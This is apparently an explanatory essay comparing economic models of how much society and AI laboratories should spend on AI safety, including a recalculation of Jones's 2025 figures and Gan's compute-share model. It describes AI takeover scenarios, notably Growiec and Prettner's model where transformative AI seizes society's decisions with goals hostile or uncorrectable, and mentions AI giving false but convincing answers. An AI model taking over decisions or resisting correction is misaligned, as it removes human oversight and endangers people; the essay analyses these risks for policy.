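The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones's risk function sets income over the whole ten-year period equal to 1, which a footnote to his calibration confirms by treating one year's GDP as 1/T. Spending a share x of income therefore correctly buys ten years' worth of risk reduction. But he measures the value of life, 180 before the adjustments, in years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods of consumption, it would be 18. The benefit is therefore ten times too large relative to the cost.

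The mismatch is easiest to see in the approximate formula that Jones gives for intuition:

x ≈ W − 1/(ξ × T) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 40%

W is measured in years of income, while the other two terms are shares of ten years' income. Dividing W by ten to match them gives 0.06 − 0.2, which is negative, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The corrected figures from here on are not Jones's. They come from solving his equation again with his own values, but with the cost counted in every year. The baseline condition becomes

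2^(10x) = 0.423 × (1 − x)²

which no positive x can satisfy, because the left side is never below 1 and the right side never reaches it. The first dollar returns 42 cents. If the value of life stays in single years of consumption, the same equation reproduces the published optimum in all twelve cases, so a difference in rounding or method is an unlikely explanation.

The optimum is still zero if Jones meant a single year of spending. In slides from August 2025, Jones does call x a "one-time investment", but one year of spending would also have to reduce risk by less. Spending 15.8% of one year's GDP would remove about 10% of the removable risk, a reduction worth 6% of a year's income. The first dollar again returns 42 cents.

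The January 2025 draft already included the 15.8% figure, based on the same baseline values. The August slides repeat the formulas and the simulation results. In the abstract of the version published as a book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) still claims that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) repeated the quick argument for 5% a year over two decades and added that a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. Jones neither corrects nor defends the units in either set of slides.

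The quick argument avoids the mistake because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years. Its weakness, which Jones admits in the slides, is that it does not account for how effective the spending is.

### How much risk would justify the spending

If the cost is counted every year, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4% rather than 0.24%. Discounting the later payments would lower this threshold only slightly, to about 2.3%. The next table varies the risk and keeps the other baseline values. Jones published the first three figures in its second column, and the rest are recalculations.

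| Risk without spending | Optimum with Jones's units | Optimum with the cost counted every year | Return on the first dollar, cost counted every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% | $0.21 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% | $0.42 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% | $0.85 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% | $1.27 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% | $2.12 |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% | $4.23 |

The corrected optimal spending at a given risk equals the optimum calculated with Jones's units at a tenth of that risk. His 8.3% for a risk of 0.5% is therefore the optimum for a risk of 5%, and his 15.8% for a risk of 1% is the optimum for a risk of 10%.

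Many AI researchers consider these higher risks plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He chose 1% to be conservative, and in his units that was still enough to justify spending. With the cost counted in full, optimal spending in the United States is zero at a 1% risk and about $2.6 trillion a year at 5%.

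Optimal spending rises abruptly once the risk passes 2.4%, the level above which any spending is worthwhile. A risk only just above that level justifies the $100 billion in Jones's later slides, and a risk of about 2.6% is enough to justify his headline figure of 1% of GDP a year.

Of the eleven variations Jones tried, only the one that counts a future generation still gives a positive optimum, between 3% and 5% of GDP depending on how future lives are discounted. The case in which a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk nearly breaks even, returning 98 cents on the first dollar. With everything else at the baseline, a life would have to be worth about $24 million for spending to be worthwhile. Jones says the $10 million figure leaves out any benefits from AI, such as longer lives, so a higher figure isn't absurd.

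Counting the cost every year changes the simulation results just as much. Roughly 85% of the main runs would give an optimum of zero, compared with the 33.1% Jones reports, and average optimal spending would fall from 8.1% to about 0.5% of GDP. If a planner had to choose one amount without knowing which run was true, the first dollar would return about 50 cents on average, so the planner would spend nothing. But if the risk could lie anywhere from 0% to 10%, as in Jones's higher-risk simulations, the first dollar would return about $2.50.

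Consumption also equals GDP in the model, but US GDP per person is about $85,000, not $56,000. With the larger figure, a $10 million life is worth 118 years of income instead of 180. That change alone would reduce the published 15.8% to about 11%. Combined with ten years of cost, it would raise the risk at which spending becomes worthwhile to about 3.6%.

### The shape of the curve

An optimum of exactly zero depends on both the shape of Jones's risk function and its parameter values. Because it takes a whole year's GDP to remove half of the removable risk, and the curve starts out almost straight, the first billion dollars reduces risk barely more than the hundredth billion. Someone who thinks there is cheap, useful safety work still unfunded would draw a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens.

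Jones's rough calculation with the elasticity allows for such a curve. It gave 1.8% of GDP, which falls to about 0.18% if the value of life is measured against ten years of consumption. That is around $56 billion a year for the American economy in early 2026, even with a risk of only 1%. The result requires that, when spending is that small, 1% more of it still lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. In Jones's own risk function it lowers the risk by less, because the elasticity shrinks towards zero as spending does.

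Both calculations use a risk of 1% and a life worth $10 million, but one gives optimal spending of zero and the other gives $56 billion. The results differ mostly because of different assumptions about what the first few billion dollars would accomplish. An assumption about what a full year's GDP would accomplish is of little help in estimating that.

Jones also assumes that the risk only falls as spending rises. His ξ can be close to zero but never negative, so his simulations don't include the possibility that spending makes matters worse. In the replies to Impatient_Longtermist's forum post about the paper, one reader asked how much risk reduction a dollar was supposed to buy, and worried that $100 billion a year from a government could do net harm, given how often people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

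Another reply pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, about 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. That comparison may well matter to a donor with a fixed budget, but it doesn't bear on Jones's question in the same way. The consumer in his calculation gives up ordinary consumption to pay for safety, and how much an American would pay to survive doesn't depend on how cheaply someone else's life can be saved.

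### Asteroids as a test of the value of life

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts the main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk. But she doubts that the value of a statistical life should be used for extinction at all. She doesn't raise the question of units.

Governments normally apply that value to things like road and air safety, where most of the people who pay for the protection also receive it. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. But a country that pays to prevent human extinction also protects people in every other country, who pay nothing. Jones also has to assume that the loss of everybody is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

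Chevalier chose asteroids as a danger with the same features. She roughly estimates that, if nobody does anything, the chance of one destroying the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million each year. NASA has been working on defences since 2015 and deflected a harmless asteroid in a test in 2022. She guesses that this work has permanently halved the danger, and generously puts its cost at $3 billion. By these estimates, the programme removes a 1.2 in 100,000 risk of death for each of 340 million Americans over ten years, preventing about 4,100 expected deaths.

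Dividing $3 billion by 4,100 gives a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. If Jones had used $0.75 million, his published baseline optimum would have been zero even with his own units.

Chevalier doesn't conclude that a life is worth only $0.75 million. Her estimate of what the programme achieved is a guess, and returns may diminish or the test may have gone better than its planners expected, either of which would raise the implied value. People may also find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey that she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. The low spending may therefore be underprovision, in which case it can't be used to work out the right amount.

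Jones's model assumes that society acts as one, and he doesn't say which government or institution would pay. Chevalier suggests reading the model as if every national government contributed in proportion to its GDP. The percentages are then the same as for the United States alone, but the dollar amounts are several times larger, and so is the amount needed to halve the removable risk. Asteroid defence gives little reason to expect governments to share the spending this way. The United States and Europe pay for nearly all of it, and Chevalier estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States.

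## Other calculations of the socially optimal effort

Jones's result depends heavily on what the first few billion dollars of safety spending would achieve, which nobody knows. Other economists have asked questions that don't require this knowledge. How much risk of extinction should society accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much would it pay to get rid of the risk altogether? Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask both and conclude that society invests far too little in AI safety. (Their title uses the common slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.)

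### The largest risk worth taking

Growiec and Prettner study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They break the path to disaster into steps. The AI arrives with probability p₁. It then takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂, after which people can no longer interfere. With probability p₃, its goals conflict with human survival from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that nobody can correct the goals when circumstances change. The probability of doom is

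p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

which is about 19% if each of the four probabilities is 50%.

The takeover is also where the reward comes from. Growiec and Prettner assume that human decision-makers hold the economy back, so that consumption grows by 1.75% a year while people stay in charge. With machines making every decision, growth could reach 30%, which is about as fast as computing hardware has accumulated in the past. The planner has to choose between slow growth without danger and fast growth with some chance that everybody dies at the takeover. The largest risk worth taking is

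1 − (welfare with slow growth ÷ welfare with fast growth)

With a discount rate of 3% a year and a realistic degree of risk aversion, this comes to 0.28%. If the AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, the planner would build it only if it did so at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never build it.

### Curvature and the value of a year

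The 0.28% depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and death has a utility of zero. The parameter θ is the curvature. When θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

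At a θ of 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, the value behind the 0.28% figure, utility has a maximum, and the published results imply that people today are already at 99.5% of it. Even infinite wealth, delivered on the day of the takeover, would therefore justify a risk of only 0.36%. The 99.5% comes from an implied current consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. An American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so this ratio amounts to assuming that a person could survive on one dollar a year.

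This assumption also makes life very valuable compared with consumption. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when θ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when θ is 2. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks almost the same question and values a year of life at six years of consumption. He spreads the value of a life, $10 million, over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, and divides that by annual consumption of about $40,000.

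The next table uses Jones's value in Growiec and Prettner's equation and keeps their growth and discount rates. The last column is a recalculation, not a published result.

| Curvature θ | Largest acceptable risk, as published | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Curvature still matters a good deal in the last column, but the planner is no longer extremely cautious. A planner who would refuse a 0.3% risk under the published assumptions would accept a risk fifty times as large if a year of life were worth what American agencies' figures suggest.

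Economists estimate θ from how individuals take risks and spread their consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner caution that nobody knows whether the same number describes how humanity should treat the risk of its own extinction. They also suspect that the people who will decide, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, are unusually willing to take risks.

### Longer lives as a reason to accept danger

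Jones's planner compares 2% growth without AI to 10% growth with it. The largest acceptable risk is 35% when θ is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%.

Better medicine changes the acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does. If AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when θ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when θ is 3.

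Simple arithmetic explains most of this jump. Jones's planner discounts the future by 2% a year, 1 percentage point of which is the death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which raises the total value of the future by a third. A 25% chance of losing everything would exactly cancel that gain. The ceiling on utility also doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, because they add time at the same level of satisfaction.

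Jones finds that, without the medical gains from AI, a planner who cares more about the future accepts less risk. With those gains, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of his cases, where the yearly discount falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with it. The future is then worth about eleven times as much with AI, mostly because people live longer in the very distant future. This result seems to be a reason to be wary of undiscounted sums rather than a reason to take a 90% risk.

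Safety effort matters more when AI can cure diseases, even though the planner would accept a risk of up to 29%. If the planner is indifferent at that risk, a world with successful AI must be worth about 1.4 times as much as a world without it, so each percentage point of extinction risk threatens 1.4 times as much and removing it is worth more money. But safety work that delays the technology has a further downside if people die each year whom AI could have saved. Jones leaves safety investment out of his model, though he notes that it might be best to wait until the risk has come down. Models of optimal delay cover that choice.

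### Paying for certain safety

For their second question, Growiec and Prettner assume that nobody can stop AI, but that the planner can replace a dangerous takeover with a perfectly safe one by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. They answer it only for a θ of 1, because at higher values the planner would give up nearly all consumption.

The planner would pay 87.5% of consumption each year to remove a 10% chance of extinction at the takeover, again with growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%. The planner would pay 25% to remove a 1% chance of extinction at the takeover and a further 1% chance fifty years later. The payment for removing these two small risks is at least 12% at all the growth and discount rates they try, which is why they say the planner would pay at least 10% even at low estimates of the danger.

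These percentages seem less drastic in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of consumption keeps an eighth of it, and growth at that rate brings consumption back to its original level in seven years. Giving up 25% permanently means reaching each standard of living about one year later.

The two 1% risks are also conditional on an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner match them to the view of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01%. To reproduce his number, they suppose that transformative AI arrives with a probability of 50% and then takes over with a probability of 1%, so a takeover happens in only one case out of 200. A society would pay the 25% only if it knew that a takeover was coming. By the same method, a planner who didn't know whether one was coming would pay about 0.14% of consumption to remove the same risks, which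 is still around $27 billion a year for the United States.

All of these figures are the willingness to pay for guaranteed safety, which no known amount of spending can buy. How much the planner should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. With the same willingness to pay of 87.5% of consumption, the planner should spend $10 billion if that were enough to make AI perfectly safe, and nothing if no amount of money made any difference.

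Growiec and Prettner compare this ceiling with actual spending and call the present underinvestment "colossal". The comparison shows that society has a great deal to gain if money can buy safety. Calculating how much society should spend would require a function like Jones's that relates spending to risk, which their model lacks.

### A priced list of measures

Shulman and Thornley do connect money to risk, but at only one level of spending. They list measures that the American government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, estimate their cost, and check whether the benefits exceed it.

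Their risk figures come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the danger over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%

This is about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly over the century. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of at most nine billion, so the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years. That is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

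The whole package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Shulman and Thornley judge that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average, at a cost of about $2.2 million each. On their most cautious assumptions, each dollar spent yields about $1.60 in benefits. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. If they also assume a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, each dollar yields more than $20.

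The 0.1-point figure is Shulman and Thornley's judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge collection of worlds that all fit the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one out of every thousand. That claim is modest, but no experiment or historical record supports it. Whether the package is worth its cost also depends on how one values life. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, a 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, it would be worth half as much, and the package as a whole would cost more than it is worth unless it reduced the risk by more.

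The measures they price individually add up to about $320 billion, most of it for pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. So the favourable ratio is little evidence about AI spending on its own. On the cautious assumptions, the $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI is 10% a century, or roughly 1% a decade, the money has to remove about 1/700 of the AI risk per decade.

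Shulman and Thornley want governments to fund every measure that passes such a test. If the list of measures were complete, this rule would lead to the planner's optimum, because the last measure funded would just break even. Their list isn't complete, so the $400 billion is better read as a minimum for three dangers together. They also set a political upper limit on spending. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might pay researchers to abandon risky technologies, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept the taxes, and Shulman and Thornley don't think governments should fund such projects.

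### Counting strangers' lives

An extension of Jones's model adds some concern for people in other countries. Its consumer divides income among consumption, AI safety and aid that saves lives abroad. The amount countries already spend on such aid gives a rough idea of how much they care about strangers. Because safety work protects about eight billion people at once, even slight concern for each of them can add up to a large total.

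The extension starts from Jones's rough calculation with the elasticity, in which optimal spending was 1.8% of GDP, and raises that figure to 4%. It uses the same units, so counting ten years of cost would lower the 4% to about 0.4% if the altruistic part shrinks in proportion.

For altruism to double the optimum, Americans would have to value foreigners' lives quite highly. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The lives of everyone else would add as much again only if Americans together valued each foreigner's life at more than $400,000. The best health charities save a life for about $5,000 and could use more money, which suggests a much lower figure. Ordinary aid programmes cost more per life saved, which suggests a higher one. The extension's author believes that aid budgets greatly understate how much people care about others.

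This changes little for someone who has already decided to give away most of their income, because for them the model reduces to funding whatever saves the most lives per dollar.

### When faster growth is safer

The calculations so far treat growth as the reward for taking a risk, but growth can also reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stagnation is safe only if no existing technology is dangerous. In a world that already has nuclear weapons, stagnation means living with them indefinitely.

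Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and that the next stage of development will be safe. Taking fifty years to reach that stage involves a total risk of about 5%, and taking twenty-five years halves that risk.

In their second mechanism, a planner sacrifices a growing share of output for safety as people get richer. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) explain the reason in an earlier version of the paper: another dollar of consumption means less to richer people, and the future they stand to lose is worth more. The yearly risk may first rise with technology and then fall as the sacrifices grow, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Kuznets's hump-shaped curve for inequality. In Growiec and Prettner's summary of the model, humanity survives in the long run only if the share of output it consumes falls towards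 zero fast enough. Consumption can still rise every year if the economy is growing.

By this reasoning, the socially optimal share of GDP to spend on safety rises as society grows richer and technology becomes more powerful.

How far the argument applies to AI depends on the type of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish state risk, which comes from technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from the experiments that create new ones. Faster growth reduces state risk by shortening exposure to it, but doesn't change transition risk if the same experiments happen sooner. If two experiments in one year are more than twice as dangerous as one, faster growth increases transition risk, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in *Strategy* (2026) on the business blog 2PM. The growth rate that minimizes total risk is then finite, but still above zero as long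 as there is any state risk.

A transition risk is a one-off danger at an AI takeover. Faster AI development would have to reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, enough to offset this risk. Growiec and Prettner doubt that it could, because they think AI is by far the largest threat.

There are also objections to the second mechanism. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and will keep doing so however rich they are. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, noted that if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, it may be safer never to move toward that peak. Aschenbrenner conceded in his original draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research has steeply diminishing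 returns.

The first objection is the most serious for underprovision. The hump appears because a planner chooses the safety effort. If competition keeps actual effort below the planner's level, greater wealth may bring more dangerous technology without the sacrifices the planner would make for safety.

### Comparing the answers

| Calculation | Question | Risk | Value of life | What safety effort achieves | Answer |
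|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2025) | What share of GDP to spend each year | 1% | $10 million | A year's GDP removes half of the removable risk | 15.8% as published, zero if ten years of cost count |
| Altruism extension | The same, with concern for strangers | 1% | $10 million, plus a value for foreign lives | 1% more spending removes 0.01% of the risk | 4%, up from 1.8% |
| Growiec and Prettner, first question | Largest one-off risk worth taking | Calculated | A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption | Not included | 0.28% |
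| Growiec and Prettner, second question | Price of guaranteed safety | 1% at takeover and 1% fifty years later | A year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption | Removes all risk | 25% of consumption a year |
| Shulman and Thornley | Whether a package is worth its cost | 1.85% a decade from three dangers | $7 million | $400 billion removes at least 0.1 points | Yes, with $1.60 back per dollar |
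| Jones (2023) | Largest one-off risk worth taking | Calculated | A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption | Not included | 4.9%, or 29% if AI halves mortality (θ = 2) |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Growth rate with the lowest total risk | Changes with technology and policy | Rises with wealth | Giving up consumption lowers the yearly risk | Above zero, possibly high |

Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% and Jones's 4.9% are estimates of the same quantity, so the difference between them comes from assumptions, above all the value of a year of life. The 25% of consumption and the 15.8% of GDP measure different things. The 25% is the most a society would pay for complete safety after learning that a takeover is coming, while the 15.8% is meant as the best amount to spend when each dollar achieves less than the one before.

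Shulman and Thornley's question is the closest to the one Jones asked in 2025, but they expect spending to reduce risk much more than he does. They expect $400 billion to remove about 5% of the total risk, although most of that money would go to pandemics. On Jones's baseline curve, the same sum would remove less than half of 1%. If AI safety spending were as effective as they expect their package to be, Jones's consumer would get back more than ten times as much for each dollar as on that curve. The spending would then be worthwhile even after counting all ten years of cost.

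## How much of a laboratory's computing power should go to safety

A laboratory that builds advanced AI has to divide its compute between making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Two groups have used their judgement to propose minimum shares for safety. Gan calculates how much different shares would lower the risk. In his main scenario, the best constant share for safety is about 15% of all compute. A better plan gives safety 26% for the first year and 5% after that. Both results depend on a limit he sets on how much customers may lose, so neither is an estimate of the social optimum.

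### Two targets set by judgement

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that the worst outcomes include human extinction, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. They also cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. Training bigger models won't solve the problems they list, such as AI that gives false but convincing answers. Few people have worked on many of these problems, so more research may make progress.

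These are reasons to spend more than laboratories did at the time, but they don't show that a third is the right share. Bengio and colleagues loosely describe the target as comparable to spending on capabilities, though a third for safety leaves up to two thirds for capabilities. They don't estimate how much risk the money would remove, and they say they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Their broad definition of safety includes reducing bias and defending against criminals who use AI.

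The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests that the US government could require laboratories to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The project's forecasters are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone they call Automated Coder.

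The 70% lets companies keep earning money while their capability research slows down. The 25% allows for safety research that needs a lot of compute. Companies would have to publish the code and results of this research, with a few exceptions, so a company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would be using its own compute on improvements its competitors could share. The AI Futures Project would start by requiring a minimum of about 5% for safety, which it considers harmless even if companies effectively used it all for capabilities, and would raise the minimum once the publication rules worked. It offers all these percentages as examples.

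The two targets are further apart than they look, because the 33% is a share of research compute and the 25% is a share of all compute. Gan's reference laboratory uses 55% of its compute for research of both kinds, so giving safety a third of that would take about 18% of the total. Under the other proposal, 30% of all compute doesn't go to customers, and safety would get 25 of those 30 percentage points, or 83% of research compute.

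### A model with three uses of compute

Gan starts from the split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. He follows one laboratory from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the laboratory's compute grows eightfold.

The pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on it. Halving capability research's share of compute therefore slows progress to 71% of its former pace. The laboratory finishes in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is fairly short because the laboratory's compute keeps growing while it works.

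Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard at any moment is multiplied by e^(−S). If s is the share of compute that goes to safety, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5%))

Half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute, such as learning from how models behave in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth. But the effect accumulates, and with a constant share of 14.8%, the hazard at the end of the 18 months is 43% lower than with a share of 5%.

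Half of the danger at full speed is state risk and half is transition risk, the two kinds that Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish. Both risks grow as the models become more capable.

A regulator then chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, within two limits. First, customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. That value grows with the quality of the models multiplied by the square root of the compute customers get. Second, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the laboratory. The second limit does not affect the main results, where delays never exceed five and a half months.

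### Customers or capability research

Extra compute for safety has to come from either customer service or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service for a while without delaying new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which allows more time to build safety knowledge but also prolongs exposure to danger. In Gan's scenario the extra knowledge matters more, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers. This advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as he assumes.

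Slower research also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends. The harm from the second delay depends on how much of that compute can serve them. Taking the extra safety compute from customers leaves them with 35% of all compute. If their share would jump to 95% when capability research ends, the value of their service would rise by 64%, so delay would be very harmful and taking the safety compute from customers would do less harm than taking it from capability research. If their share would only return to 45%, the value would rise by 13%, and taking the compute from capability research would do less harm. The two options do equal harm if customers' share would rise to 63.5%.

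Allowing larger customer losses also favours taking compute from capability research, because each further percentage point taken from customers hurts them more than the last. Once customers are allowed to lose about 30% of their value, taking the next point from capability research does less harm, even if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees.

The same is true if capability research already uses more than 64% of compute, since taking a percentage point from a larger share delays progress less. Judging by Anthropic's 2026 accounts, Gan thinks the company is probably above that threshold, in which case its extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

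### Why early spending does more

Knowledge gained in the first month lowers the hazard for the whole period, but by the last month there is almost no time left for new knowledge to help. A given share of compute is also worth only about a ninth as much to customers at the start as at the end, because by the end there is eight times as much compute, running models of ten times the quality.

Gan's best two-stage plan gives safety 25.8% of compute until the models are 30% of the way to the final capability level, which takes about 12 of the 18 months. The share then drops to 5%. Over the whole period, safety gets about 14% of all compute, slightly less than under a constant share of 14.8%. But the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52.1%, while the constant share lowers it to 57.7%. A twelve-stage plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety, reaches 5% at around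 month 15 and lowers the probability to 51.0%.

The AI Futures Project prefers limits on risk over a fixed share of compute for safety, partly because a fixed share slows progress mostly at low levels of capability. It would rather slow progress later, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety research.

In Gan's main scenario, better models make capability research ten times faster by the end, but a month of safety research achieves no more than it did at the start. A 5% share of the laboratory's compute is also eight times as large by then, yet it produces safety knowledge at the same rate. The productivity of safety research would have to grow more than threefold for the safety share to rise over time relative to the customers' share, and even that might not be enough. Gan also assumes that lessons from weaker models work just as well on stronger ones. If early lessons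 lost half their value, the case for starting early would be weaker.

### How far the risk falls

The next table shows how much the result depends on the customers' permitted loss. The last column assumes that customers can use all the compute freed at the finish. In the other columns, all the compute for extra safety comes from the customers' share. The safety shares in the last two rows follow from Gan's formulas.

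| Value that customers may lose | Constant safety share | Probability of catastrophe, constant share | Probability, twelve stages | Probability, twelve stages, if capability research may also slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

With the 11.5% limit, almost all of the gain comes from timing the customers' sacrifice well. Also slowing capability research would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point, even if customers could use none of the compute this frees. With the highest limit, slowing research lowers the risk by another nine points.

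Gan also starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, which the twelve-stage plan lowers to 13.8%. He scales the hazard at every moment by the same factor, so the plan removes about 49% of the total hazard in both cases. This result is therefore not a separate test of the plan. The plan would lower a 10% probability to 5.3%.

### The two targets in the same equations

Gan doesn't calculate what the two published targets would achieve. The first two rows below are his results, and the others are recalculated from his equations. The one-third row assumes that a third of research compute goes to safety, with the increase taken from capability research. The last row assumes, as the AI Futures Project does, that 25 percentage points of compute used for safety advance capabilities as much as another 5 points used for capability research would.

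| Plan | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Delay | Probability of catastrophe, from 75% | From 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% | 25% |
| Best constant share within the 11.5% limit | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 58% | 16% |
| A third of research compute | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% | 2 months | 47% | 13% |
| A quarter of all compute, paid for by customers | 50% | 25% | 25% | None | 46% | 12% |
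| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% | 10 months | 19% | 4% |

The last two rows have the same safety share, but risk is much lower in the last row. Most of the difference comes from cutting capability research to a tenth of its former share, which gives safety knowledge ten more months to build up. A minimum share of computing power for serving customers can therefore reduce risk more than a minimum share for safety, though people don't usually count serving customers as safety effort.

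The slowdown would also impose a loss on customers of more than ten times the 11.5% limit. They would get more compute during the transition, but that would not make up for the much longer wait for better models. Under the one-third target, their loss would be between one and a half and three times the limit, depending on how much of the freed compute they could use.

### The inputs behind the 75% and the 51%

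The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty about how hard alignment will be. In the same example, the risk falls to around 40% if outside assessors can hold companies to a maximum level of risk while the United States stays ahead of China.

Gan uses the 40% to work out how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. He sets the learning rate so that a 12-month pause at the start, during which the laboratory keeps its usual 5% for safety, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. But the original example describes a different policy and doesn't mention a 12-month pause. Gan acknowledges that he chose to interpret the 40% this way, and that doing so makes safety research productive.

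If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, the twelve-stage plan would leave a 58% probability of catastrophe instead of 51%. If it lowered the risk to 30%, the plan would leave 43%. Both variations still assume the pause works well. Gan also cuts the learning rate to a quarter of its original value and leaves the underlying danger unchanged. Full speed then carries a 97.9% risk, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it only to 96.8%. That share reduces the total hazard by 12%, compared with 37% at the original learning rate.

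His main scenario also assumes that the danger ends when the laboratory reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger continues after that and fades only as safety knowledge grows, giving safety the same constant share of computing power leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. He models only one laboratory. Rivals set a deadline in his model but add no danger of their own, so extra safety work at one laboratory would probably lower the world's risk by less than the tables suggest, unless others used what it learned.

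The paper is a preprint by a single author, Gan, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output himself. Solving the equations again gives the same 57.7% for the constant share, so that arithmetic seems sound. The inputs are more doubtful, and Gan says his numbers follow from the example's judgements and are not estimates.

### A limit on losses in place of an optimum

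Unlike a social planner, Gan's regulator does not weigh the lives saved against the services lost. The 11.5% limit is a policy setting, and it largely determines the safety share. When the compute for safety comes from customers, the regulator takes as much as the limit allows.

Gan's own tests show this. He finds that the best constant share is 14.5% when the regulator doesn't know how well safety research works (slightly below 14.8% because he searches in steps of half a percentage point). A regulator who knew that safety research was only a quarter as productive, or one and a half times as productive, would choose the same 14.5%. A planner's choice would normally change with this knowledge, as it does in Jones's model.

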